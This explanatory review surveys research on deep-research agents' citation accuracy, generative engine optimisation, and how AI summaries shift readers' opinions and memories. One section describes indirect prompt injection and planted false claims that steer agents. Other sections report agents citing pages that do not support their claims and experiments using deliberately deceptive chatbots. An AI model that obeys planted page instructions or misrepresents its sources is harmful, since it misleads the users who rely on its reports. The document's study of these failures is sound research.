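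Hirsch and colleagues traced the errors in AI-Q's finished reports and attributed 84.7 percent of them to the last step, writing the report, even though that step's error rate was less than half that of the notes. This is partly because their method works backwards from the report and stops at the first mistake it finds, so if the notes and the report are both wrong, it attributes the error to the report. Most of the errors concerned citations, and about 31 percent were hallucinations.

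The researchers then gave the final writer extracts from the pages instead of notes. On 50 questions, the share of sentences supported by their links rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent. The standard errors were about 4 points each, so the improvement could be due to chance.

### How many claims have support?

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research 130 questions and write reports with citations. The links from the 11 models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google nearly always worked, and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39 percent (GPT-5 Mini) to 77 percent (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims.

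In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on 100 difficult questions, most of which they chose because other agents had hallucinated on them. They checked claims in the visible intermediate steps as well as in the reports.

| Audit | Systems | What the judge checked | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 models from three large companies | Claims against the cited page | 39–77% |
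| Zhan and colleagues | Six research agents | Claims in intermediate steps and reports | 68–78% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Five deep research products | Citations | 50–79% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Three open-source agents | Report sentences that need a citation | 7–59% |

Other benchmarks give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. In another, based on real Perplexity requests, the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality.

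As with search answers, much of the difference between results comes from how they are scored. Hirsch and colleagues count a sentence without a citation as a failure, while a check that covers only existing citations ignores it. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which probably lowers the scores they report. The judges are also imperfect. When Hirsch and colleagues checked theirs on 50 sentences, people chose the same label as the judge 76 percent of the time.

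Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times an agent could use its tools, such as web search. As the limit rose from 2 uses to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of Claude's decline came before 50 uses. The test covered only two models, so it doesn't show that more research makes reports worse in general. A longer search may lead an agent to attempt more specific claims, which are harder to support.

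### Compared with a quick search answer

In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested search and deep research modes on the same 303 questions, 168 of which were debate questions. They counted an answer as one-sided if it lacked arguments for at least one side, and as overconfident if it was also written in the most confident tone on a five-point scale.

| Product, search → deep research | One-sided | Overconfident | Relevant statements without support | Accurate citations |
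|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70% → 55% | 16% → 15% | 59% → 13% | 31% → 79% |
| Perplexity | 83% → 63% | 82% → 6% | 32% → 98% | 49% → 58% |
| You.com | 52% → 63% | 19% → 20% | 31% → 75% | 68% → 72% |
| Copilot | 49% → 95% | 30% → 0% | 23% → 90% | 66% → 62% |

Deep research made answers from Perplexity and Copilot sound much less confident. The results for one-sidedness are mixed, and the wording of the questions encouraged one-sided answers. One question was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and an agent that only answers the question will list reasons on one side. A better answer would also mention that the premise is disputed. GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers in opposite directions when the researchers reversed the framing.

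The figures for unsupported statements look unreliable. In both GPT-5 modes, the share of statements relevant to the question and the share of relevant statements without support add up to exactly 100 percent, though nothing in the definitions requires this. Perplexity's result is also odd, because if only about 2 percent of its relevant statements had support, nearly all of its accurate citations must have been for statements that didn't help to answer the question. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether agents are more faithful than quick search answers.

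A report can also sound cautious and still overstate its findings. In the research reports that Singha Roy and colleagues examined, many of the main conclusions went beyond the evidence.

### Early pages and repeated claims

An agent may open many pages and base its report on the first few. Zhan and colleagues found that agents used far fewer passages from later stages of their research, even when the later pages were more relevant. In Gemini and OpenAI's agent, more than 57 percent of the errors that led to other errors occurred in the first third of the process. These errors rarely spread to the research plan, since at most 1.8 percent of any agent's planned steps were based on an earlier hallucination.

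The researchers also grouped similar passages. Among the most relevant groups, agents ignored 84 percent of the small ones and 74 percent of the large ones. Zhan and colleagues interpret this as a preference for repeated information, which would make a warning that appears on only one page easy to miss. But some of the difference could come from how they measured use. They counted a group as used if the agent had drawn on any passage in it, so a large group had more chances to count.

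### Pages written for the machine

Website owners have long edited their pages to rank higher in search results. Some now also edit them so that AI systems will use and cite them, a practice called generative engine optimisation (GEO). *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) reports that Aggarwal and colleagues, who published the original GEO experiment in 2024, found that several kinds of edits could make a page more visible in AI answers.

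One measure of a page's visibility in an AI answer is the share of the answer's words that appear in sentences citing the page. If 50 of an answer's 200 words are in such sentences, the page scores 25 percent. A high score doesn't mean that the answer represents the page correctly. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) therefore measured the faithfulness and quality of the answers as well as visibility.

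The early benchmarks also placed the edited text directly in the model's input, alongside a fixed set of competitors. On the real web, a search engine has to find the page first. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) introduced a test that publishes rewritten product pages online and observes how AI search engines rank them. The test includes a program that flags rewrites whose numbers are unfaithful to the original page, since a rewrite can improve a page's ranking while making it less accurate.

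Evidence from live systems suggests that editing has limits. In *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026), a study of 102 brands on five AI search engines, a brand's existing stature was the strongest influence on its initial visibility. The data came from a company's own GEO platform, but this finding does little to promote its product. *From Prompt to Recommendation* reports that four engines cited very few of the same pages for the same prompt, so an edit that works on one may have no effect on another. These studies mostly concern search answers and recommendations and provide little evidence about long research reports.

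Some text is planted to steer the AI system. It can be a false claim, like the invented hot-dog championship that Google repeated, or an instruction that the model mistakes for part of its task, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) points out that helpful edits and planted instructions both reach the model as text on a page. It proposes judging them by whether they are truthful, preserve the meaning, are disclosed and contain no hidden instructions.

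Agents are probably more exposed to planted claims than single-step search because they open more pages. A planted claim that gets into an agent's notes can end up in the report, as the invented Space Force commitment did. How often this happens in ordinary use is unclear.

### What the user sees

A report's citations don't show everything that shaped it. Peec's *Read vs cited in deep research*, based on session logs from June 2026, found that ChatGPT's agent read far more pages than it cited. In one log, the agent found nothing specific to cite and decided to "rely on general knowledge, as no citation is required here".

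Some products list the pages they consulted, but these lists can change without explanation. On August 8, 2026, the average number of pages ChatGPT listed per answer rose overnight from 11.6 to 22.5, according to Searchable's *ChatGPT's research depth doubled*. Searchable couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had started reading more pages or only listing more of them. Searchable sells services to brands that want to appear in AI answers, and there is little independent evidence on this point.

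Interfaces also differ in how much of the process they reveal. Zhan and colleagues could not assess Grok's planning because its website didn't show it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that even a full log of an agent's actions is not enough, and that each key claim should link to specific evidence. A reader who opened the articles cited for the Space Force claim could find that they don't support it, but couldn't tell that a search summary had added it.

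## Do AI summaries change what readers think and decide?

In most experiments on whether AI summaries change people's opinions, researchers slanted the summaries on purpose. These experiments are good evidence that a summary can persuade, but weaker evidence about whether it persuades more than the same content from a person or a list of links. They are weaker still as evidence about whether the distortions in real products are large enough to matter.

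### One-sided summaries on a search page

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. For each topic, participants saw the same twelve results in random order, of which four emphasised benefits, four emphasised harms and four were neutral. About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The rest also saw a 100-word AI summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o wrote each summary from the page's headlines and snippets, with an instruction to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

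The table shows how far people's answers on six-point scales moved toward the summary, with the shift in standard deviations in brackets.

| | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, compared with no summary | 0.38 (0.25) | 0.40 (0.27) |
| Intention to consume the product, compared with no summary | 0.15 (0.09), not significant | 0.35 (0.21) |
| Views on policy, compared with no summary | 0.06 (0.04), not significant | 0.34 (0.23) |
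| Attitude, top of the page compared with the middle | 0.15 (0.10), not significant | 0.26 (0.17) |

Attitudes moved in each direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which measures how much people's opinions ordinarily vary. A randomly chosen person who saw the benefit summary would have a more favourable attitude than a randomly chosen person who saw no summary about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the summary had no effect. People who saw the same twelve results but opposite summaries differed by about half a standard deviation.

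The evidence on intentions and policy is weaker. Xu and colleagues report that summaries influenced both, but they base this on a joint test, which can be significant even when only one kind of summary has an effect. The harm summaries affected both outcomes, but the benefit summaries had no significant effect on either.

Persuasion isn't always harmful. A summary of the dangers of raw milk moves readers toward official health advice, while a summary of its benefits moves them away. Nobody in the experiment read a balanced summary, so the results only show the effect of one-sided summaries.

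Benefit summaries had more influence on people who trusted AI and on people less familiar with the topic. People often search for topics they know little about, so they may be most open to influence when they use these tools. But participants rated their familiarity after seeing the page, so the page could have changed their answers.

### Is it anchoring?

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too much on the first piece of information when making a judgement, so that later information adjusts the first impression instead of replacing it. Search engines usually put AI summaries at the top of the page, where Xu and colleagues expected anchoring to give them more influence. They also point to primacy, the tendency to remember best what came first.

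The results only partly fit this idea. Moving a summary from the middle of the page to the top had a small effect on attitudes and no significant effect on intentions or policy views. If the overall shift for harm summaries is the average of the shifts at the two positions, these summaries moved attitudes by about 0.53 points at the top and 0.27 in the middle. Putting them at the top may therefore have doubled their effect. But even summaries that came after several search results had some influence, which anchoring can't easily explain.

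A simpler explanation is that the summary repeated one side's arguments in an easily absorbed form. Participants spent about as long on the page whether or not it had a summary, so those who read the summary may have spent less time on the results, including any that contradicted it.

### Summaries against customer reviews

In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 American adults imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, they first saw the seller's Amazon description. Half then read an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and the other half read the reviews before the summary. Everyone rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales after each step.

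The researchers took Amazon's real summaries and made an opposite version of each by reversing its judgements. In the positive summary of the camera, for example, the autofocus was "fast and better than the A7Riii", and in the negative one it was slow and no better. The two versions covered the same features in the same order, so differences in topic or length could not explain their effects.

On average, ratings moved 0.64 points toward the summary. The next table breaks this down, using shifts calculated from the researchers' regression coefficients for a product whose rating before the summary was average.

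| Shift in attitude toward the summary | Summary before reviews | Summary after reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Positive summary | 0.30 | 0.16 |

A negative summary that came first had by far the largest effect. Part of the difference between the effects of negative and positive summaries may come from the rating scale. If the seller's description had already led someone to give a rating of 4 out of 5, a positive summary could raise it by only one point, but a negative one could lower it by three. Wang and colleagues adjusted for the earlier rating, but their adjustment would not fully remove this problem.

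When the summary conflicted with the reviews, people sided with the reviews, though the researchers had predicted the opposite. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." A conflict increased the reviews' influence by about 0.67 points and the summary's by less than 0.1.

The reviews contained more detail and stronger emotion than the AI summary. One negative camera review, for example, told readers in capital letters not to buy the camera. The same words might have been just as effective in an AI summary, so this result doesn't prove that people discount a text because AI wrote it.

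The evidence for anchoring is also weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues found that ratings moved further when the summary came first, and took this as support. But they measured the size of each shift, not whether the final rating was closer to the first source. Reviews moved ratings about as much after a summary as before one, so a summary's early advantage often disappeared once people read the reviews.

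That correction depends on people reading further. Aral and colleagues cite research in which Google users clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits that showed an AI summary and in 15 percent of visits that didn't. Google chooses which queries get a summary, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference. But users clicked no ordinary result in most visits of either kind, and when a summary appeared, it may have been the only version they read.

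### Influence that readers don't notice

After each product, Wang and colleagues asked people to rank the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. In about 28 percent of cases, people ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had changed their rating more. The reverse happened in about 5 percent of cases.

The researchers conclude that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries. That is plausible, but the question was about helpfulness, not influence. A summary may strongly influence a shopper who then reads the reviews and reasonably finds them more helpful because they explain the problem.

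Noticing a slant may not protect people either. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people who talked with politically biased chatbots shifted their opinions and budget allocations toward the chatbot's bias, whichever party they supported. Recognising the bias did not reduce its effect, though people who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected. The chatbots were deliberately biased and, unlike a summary, could respond to objections.

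### Disagreements that look balanced

A summary can also keep people from changing their minds. In *Narratives and Perspectives* (2026), Govers, Sew and colleagues showed 144 people simulated social media threads about political topics. Some saw an AI summary of the main arguments, which made polarised threads seem more balanced than they were and led readers to change their opinions less. Others saw the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, which made them conform to the majority more than reading the comments alone did.

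Suppose nine commenters oppose a new law and one supports it. A summary with a paragraph on each side wrongly suggests that opinion is evenly split, but it may also keep readers from following the crowd. An accurate summary, such as "90 percent disagree", could influence readers more than the misleading one by pushing them toward the majority, even if the nine have poor arguments.

Govers and colleagues generated the comments with GPT-4.5 and fixed how long people could read. Real threads have familiar names, jokes and replies that continue for days, so these effects could be much larger or smaller on a live platform.

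Summaries can shape what people write as well as what they think. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated social media in which users' comments became more similar to the AI summary. The comments were also of higher quality, but people took part less. The researchers call the summaries "informational anchors", but people may have borrowed a summary's wording without adopting its view.

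### A slant that nobody asked for

In the studies described so far, researchers slanted the summaries deliberately. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) also tested what a model writes by default. In this study, 1,912 Americans read accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the first ethnic studies departments. The accounts came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote a default version, a liberal one and a conservative one. All were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

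| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The result for the default summaries is the most relevant to daily use because nobody had asked for a slant, but the effect is small. The change was from 3.47 to 3.57, and both numbers are about halfway between "moderate" (3) and "somewhat liberal" (4), though Shu and colleagues describe it as a move from a moderate stance toward a somewhat liberal one. When they looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect in any group.

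The liberal version moved all three groups by about 0.2 points each. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives. This may be because GPT-4o wrote more convincingly when the requested view was closer to its default, so the difference may come from the texts rather than the readers.

Wikipedia is a sensible comparison, since many people would otherwise read it, but it isn't a neutral baseline. The experiment shows that GPT-4o's accounts led to more liberal answers than Wikipedia's, but not which of the two was closer to a fair account. It also covered only two events, both protests, though in further tests GPT-4o tended to frame similar events in a liberal way. The model is now old, and others may lean differently or not at all.

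### What happens when a hedge disappears

Many AI rewrites turn a tentative claim into a plain statement. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured how much such a change affects belief. They asked 304 Americans to rate factual claims and opinions from 0 (certainly false, or completely disagree) to 100 (certainly true, or completely agree), then to read an AI response and answer again.

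The responses came in three tones. The hedged version used phrases such as "I'm not sure", the neutral version had no such phrases, and the emphatic version added words such as "undoubtedly". The researchers measured the change in belief as

shift = *a* × (answer after − answer before),

where *a* is 1 if the AI supported the claim and −1 if it opposed it. Someone who goes from 60 to 45 after the AI opposes a claim has a shift of 15. This person has also crossed the midpoint, which counts as a change of side.

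| Tone of the AI response | Average shift toward it |
|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 |
| Neutral | 15.6 |
| Emphatic | 13.2 |

Removing the hedge increased the shift by nearly half. Adding emphatic words to a plain statement did not increase it further, and emphatic responses did not make people change sides significantly more often than hedged ones did. Changing "may" to "is" could therefore matter more than changing "is" to "undoubtedly is", and it is also harder to notice.

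In this experiment the AI expressed doubt about its own answer, whereas a phrase such as "the study suggests" in a summary reports someone else's doubt. That phrase is also milder than "I cannot provide a definitive answer", so dropping it may have a smaller effect.

Hedging also made people less likely to accept correct answers in the factual tasks, where the AI was always right. Wu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers. A hedge helps when it reflects real uncertainty, so it is better to preserve the source's degree of confidence than simply to add more caution.

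Repeated AI rewriting can remove hedges quickly. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass texts along chains of 100 steps, telling it to share the important parts. A news article lost half its hedged wording in a single step. In another test, cautious and boastful texts about artificial sweeteners both ended up moderately confident. Readers rated the final versions as more credible and polished than the originals, but less balanced. Most texts go through far fewer than 100 steps. The rewriting also changed much besides certainty, so the higher credibility can't be attributed to the missing hedges alone.

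### Compared with a person or a list of links

The fairest test of whether AI summaries are unusually persuasive would show one text to some people as an AI summary, to others under a journalist's name, and to a third group as the same statements spread over several search results. None of these experiments did this, though several came close.

Xu and colleagues' summaries contained only information that was already in the search results, so a one-sided summary can change opinions through selection and repetition alone. The same 100 words written by a person might have had the same effect. Shu and colleagues compared AI writing with human writing, but the texts framed the events differently. Wang and colleagues found no overall advantage for AI summaries over customer reviews, although the two differed in length, detail and style.

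Xu and colleagues cite studies in which political messages written or paraphrased by AI were at least as persuasive as human ones. Style may be part of the reason. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 readers with a background in machine learning could not reliably tell which research abstracts AI had written or edited. They rated AI-edited abstracts higher for trust and quality than the human-written originals, and rated abstracts written entirely by AI lowest. Their guesses about who had written an abstract also affected their ratings. The study did not measure whether readers believed the findings more.

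AI search can be faster than ordinary search for practical questions. Aral and colleagues describe two randomised experiments in which it halved the time people spent on a task. When the model was correct, people's answers were about as accurate as with ordinary search. Reading through a list of links may give people a better chance of noticing a wrong answer, but it takes more work.

On current evidence, the content and position of a summary seem to matter more than whether AI wrote it. The practical difference is scale, because a model with a consistent slant can apply it to millions of answers, rather than to one article as an editor might.

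### Are real distortions large enough to matter?

The experimental summaries were more extreme than most real ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Amazon's summaries are usually more measured than those they tested. In Alessa and colleagues' purchase experiment, wrongly positive summaries raised purchases by about 31 percentage points, but only about 4 percent of the summaries in their main test had that fault. Averaged over all summaries, the increase would be a little over one point, and the more common shift from positive to neutral would lower purchases. Even if the average effect is small, a person who buys a faulty product can suffer a serious loss.

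Evidence from browsers is also fairly reassuring. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries that Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet made of news articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The summaries were broadly accurate and showed less political bias and negative emotion than the articles. A summary that softens a partisan article misrepresents its tone, but probably sways the reader less than the article would.

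Real AI answers can still be as one-sided as the experimental ones, especially when the question is leading, as many were in Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' tests of AI search. The one-sided summaries that Xu and colleagues used may therefore be similar to the answers people get to "Why is raw milk good for you?" but unlike the answers to "Is raw milk safe?"

Daily use differs from these experiments in ways that could make the effects smaller or larger. Xu and colleagues' participants took less than five minutes on average, could not click on the results and had not chosen the topic. They also gave their opinions straight after reading. Some of the effect probably fades within days, and friends, news and experience will often counter it. People who search out of interest may also read more carefully.

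But people use these products many times a week. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* quotes Daniel Karell, the senior author of the history experiment, who calls the effects "modest" but says they "could compound" with frequent use. A consistent political lean is more likely to compound than errors that make one claim too strong and the next too weak, because those errors will partly cancel out across a person's opinions. Even so, fifty small nudges won't necessarily have fifty times the effect of one, because people may stop responding once they have heard the same argument a few times.

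Small effects could also spread from person to person. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* combines tests of language models with a theoretical analysis of AI systems that edit people's posts or add context to them. If an edited post influences its readers, and AI then edits their posts too, each round of editing adds a slight bias to the discussion. The size of the effect depends on how the theoretical model represents social influence, so the paper is better evidence that amplification is possible than that it is happening.

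Research still lacks an experiment that follows the opinions of a real product's users for weeks or months. Such an experiment is clearly feasible. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analysed a trial that ran on *The Washington Post*'s website for more than five weeks around the end of the 2024 US election campaign. In the trial, 10,922 readers saw an AI answer above their search results and 26,639 saw only the results. AI search made readers' collective attention more diverse and increased their consumption of shared information. These results concern what people read, not what they came to believe.

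## What do readers learn and misremember from AI summaries?

GPT-4o's accounts of the Seattle General Strike and the 1968 student protests slightly shifted readers' opinions, but readers also learned more facts from them than from Wikipedia. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which people read historical accounts and then answered factual questions. In the first, 193 people read about 500 words on the strike, written either by GPT-4o or by experts for a University of Washington blog. The second had the same design as the opinion experiment, with about 1,900 Americans reading Wikipedia's or GPT-4o's accounts of both events.

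In both experiments, readers of the AI text scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than readers of the human text. A randomly chosen reader of the AI text would outscore a randomly chosen reader of the human text roughly 63 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The benefit was similar across levels of income, education and digital literacy, and knowing that AI had written the text made no significant difference. Readers of the slanted AI versions also scored higher than readers of Wikipedia, so a reader can do well on a test of facts and still pick up a slant.

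The first experiment was close to a best case for AI, because the researchers gave GPT-4o the test questions and answers and told it to cover them. The second was fairer, since its questions covered facts found in every version. But each event had only one text of each kind, so the result may partly reflect those particular texts. The AI versions had shorter sentences and were easier to read, which may explain why their readers scored higher. The researchers had checked that the AI texts contained the relevant facts, and they tested only immediate recall.

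### Faster but shallower

Other research is less favourable. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* describes seven experiments by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun with more than 10,000 people. Participants learned about topics such as gardening, health and scams from a chatbot or by searching the web. According to Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources*, the chatbot users learned faster but remembered less. The advice they then wrote contained fewer concrete facts and varied less from person to person. Other people judged it less informative and less worth following.

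The two sets of results are compatible. Karell and colleagues compared two finished texts of similar length, and readers did better with the clearer one. Melumad and Yun compared a finished text with a search in which people had to choose pages and put the information together themselves, and that effort probably helps people remember. The tests also differed in difficulty, since recognising the right answer to a question is easier than producing useful advice from memory.

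For political facts, the difference may be small. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Bassignana and colleagues, 2026) cites American and British experiments in which chatbots improved people's knowledge about as much as Google Search did. So a reader who wants a few facts quickly loses little by using a good AI summary, but one who has to explain the subject to others may do better with the sources.

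### Twenty summaries of a car crash

All of this assumes that the summary is right. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, studied what happens when it is wrong. They first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to summarise two 25-second animated videos. In both, a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian, who falls and gets up again. The videos differ mainly in the road sign, a stop sign in one and a yield sign in the other.

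The researchers prompted each model five times per video for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words, without speculation. They compared the summaries with a list of 19 central details.

| Problem | Summaries affected |
|---|---|
| The collision is missing | 19 of 20 |
| A central detail is wrong | 13 of 20 |
| A minor detail is wrong | 18 of 20 |
| Something appears that was not in the video | 12 of 20 |

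The summaries left out an average of 51.6 percent of the central details. One stated that a pedestrian "slightly repositioned" but did not enter the road, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). Others added cars and pedestrians.

These figures are not general error rates, because the 20 summaries describe almost the same event and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was a small, cheap model. The prompt's minimum of 300 words for 25 seconds of simple animation may also have encouraged padding. But whatever the prompt, a summary of a crash that omits the crash is useless for most purposes.

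### The misinformation effect

The second part of the study builds on many earlier studies of memory. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. People gave higher speeds when the question used the verb "smashed" than when it used "hit". A week later, the "smashed" group was also more likely to report broken glass, although the film showed none.

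Information that people receive after an event changes what they later report about it. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. In 1978, Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns demonstrated it by showing people slides of an accident and later giving them descriptions that changed a stop sign to a yield sign, or the reverse. The false detail reduced accuracy more when people received it just before the memory test than when they received it right after the slides.

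Sim and colleagues repeated this design with an AI summary. Of the 360 American adults who began the study, 331 completed both sessions, and the analysis covers the 328 who also passed the attention checks. Each participant watched one of the two videos and returned 24 to 48 hours later. Some then read a summary that named the sign they had seen, and the rest read one that named the other sign. All participants then answered 12 two-choice questions about the video.

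| Summary | Correct about the sign |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 83.6% |
| Misleading | 44.8% |

Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reported that the misleading summaries "nearly halved" recall accuracy. That is true only compared with people who had just read the right answer. Nobody took the test after reading a summary that left the sign out, so the 38.8-point gap combines the benefit of an accurate summary with the harm of a misleading one. If people would have scored 70 percent unaided, for example, the misleading summary lowered their score by about 25 points.

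A simple model gives an idea of what happened. Suppose that a share *m* of people remember the sign, a share *f* follow the summary and a share *g* guess, and that these shares are the same in both groups. Then

accurate summary: *m* + *f* + *g*/2 = 83.6%

misleading summary: *m* + *g*/2 = 44.8%

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *f* = 38.8 percent, so nearly two in five people would have followed the summary. Because the three shares add up to 100 percent, *g* is 32.8 percent and *m* is 28.4 percent, which means that fewer than three in ten people would have relied on a correct memory of their own.

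The model can't show why people followed the summary. The summary may have altered some people's memories. Others may never have noticed the sign, or may have remembered it vaguely and trusted the summary more. The difference matters for theories of memory but much less in practice, since a witness would name the wrong sign in all three cases.

### The errors that models make and the error people read

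The researchers introduced the false sign themselves by changing a detail in one of ChatGPT's better summaries, so that the two groups' texts would otherwise match. The experiment therefore shows how a plausible false detail affects readers, but not how often real summaries contain one with this effect.

The experiment also tested a different kind of error from the models' most common one, which was leaving things out. An omission may do less damage to memory than a false statement. The summaries did not mention whether it was day or night, yet 96.6 percent of participants correctly remembered that it was day. On average, participants answered 91.4 percent of the 11 questions about other details correctly. Someone who saw the collision would probably still remember it after reading a summary that left it out, but someone who read only the summary would not learn of it.

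### Why the label made no difference

Sim and colleagues told some participants that AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Medical Insider's *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (2026) reports that, among people who read the misleading version, 46.3 percent of those who thought it came from AI were right about the sign, compared with 43.4 percent of those who thought a person had written it. The difference was not significant, and neither was any link with how much people trusted AI or how often they used chatbots.

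One possible explanation is that people store the content of a memory and its origin separately. According to BBC Science Focus' *AI has probably already faked one of your memories*, the origin can fade while the rest of the memory persists, much as people recognise an actor but can't say from which film. But participants took the test soon after reading the summary, so they had little time to forget where the details came from. A simpler explanation is that the label didn't help because it didn't tell them which detail was wrong, and knowing that AI makes mistakes gives a reader no particular reason to doubt a yield sign.

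The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit either. If the participants were split evenly, each of the four groups had about 80 people, so a ten-point improvement in accuracy from a label could easily have gone undetected.

### Summaries compared with conversations

Misleading information seems to do more harm in a conversation than in a summary. In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab had 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. After a short unrelated task, some read an honest or misleading AI summary, some discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot, and a control group did neither. Each condition had 36 people, according to PsyPost's report. GPT-4o generated the summaries and the chatbot's replies.

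In an experiment Pataranutaporn described in Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*, people given a misleading summary of an article formed more false memories than people given no summary, and people who used a misleading chatbot formed significantly more than those given the misleading summary. Both misled groups also retained less of the article's true information and were less confident about what they did retain.

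The chatbot's greater effect is not surprising, because a conversation can repeat a false claim and answering the chatbot makes people think about it. The size of the effect is uncertain, since there were only 12 people per article in each condition. The chatbot also had instructions to mislead people, which ordinary products don't have.

Two related experiments by the MIT group, each with 200 people, did not use summaries but suggest that AI can cause false memories more generally. In one, people watched a video of a crime, and then a chatbot interviewed them, asking some misleading questions. The chatbot induced 1.7 times as many false memories as a written survey did, and the number had not fallen a week later. In the other, *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), people saw images and later saw altered versions of them. AI-generated videos made from edited images roughly doubled the number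 of false recollections.

### Trusting an assistant that has been right so far

Møller and colleagues tested whether people check the source when they have it in front of them. They asked 917 people in the US and Britain three rounds of three questions about short news and history videos. One group had only the videos. A second also had an AI assistant, based on Gemini 3 Flash, that had processed the videos. A third had the same assistant, but in the last round it gave plausible wrong answers more than 90 percent of the time.

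The table shows accuracy for videos of one to five minutes, partly calculated from the differences the researchers report.

| | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 86% | 50% |
| Helpful assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Deceiving assistant | 81% | 17% |

The assistant helped people when it was right. It also saved them about 25 percent of their time on the longer videos and 10 percent on those under a minute. For people who wouldn't otherwise watch the relevant part, these figures imply that an assistant is worth using if it is right more than about half the time (0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 17 = 51 percent). But they would do about as well by watching the video as by relying on an assistant that was always right.

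People's confidence did not fall when their accuracy did. It averaged about 4.5 out of 5 whether they had no assistant, a helpful one or a deceiving one. They also came to rely on the assistant more. Between the first and third rounds, the share who asked it without watching the relevant part rose by 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for long ones.

Some people did become suspicious. With short videos, the share of people who asked the assistant and then checked the video rose from 7.9 percent when the assistant was helpful to 15.7 percent when it was deceiving them, which is still a small share.

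People chose whether to watch, and those who did may have been more careful in other ways, so the gap between 81 and 17 percent can't be attributed to watching alone. The test was also harsh, because people learned to trust the assistant over two rounds and then it was wrong almost every time. A real assistant that makes occasional mistakes would lead to far fewer wrong answers, but its users would also have less reason to start checking.

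### Officers who check an AI draft

Organisations that use AI to write records usually rely on a person to review them. Police departments in the US, for example, have bought software that drafts incident reports from body-camera audio. The officer who was there reads, corrects and signs the draft.

Some errors in AI-drafted police reports are easy to catch. In Heber City, Utah, a draft said an officer had turned into a frog, because the camera had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. The department kept using AI and added more review. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) argues that absurd errors like this are the safest kind, and that it would be much more dangerous for a report to say a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he reached "toward" it. A tired officer could easily miss the difference, though it might determine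 whether a shooting looked justified.

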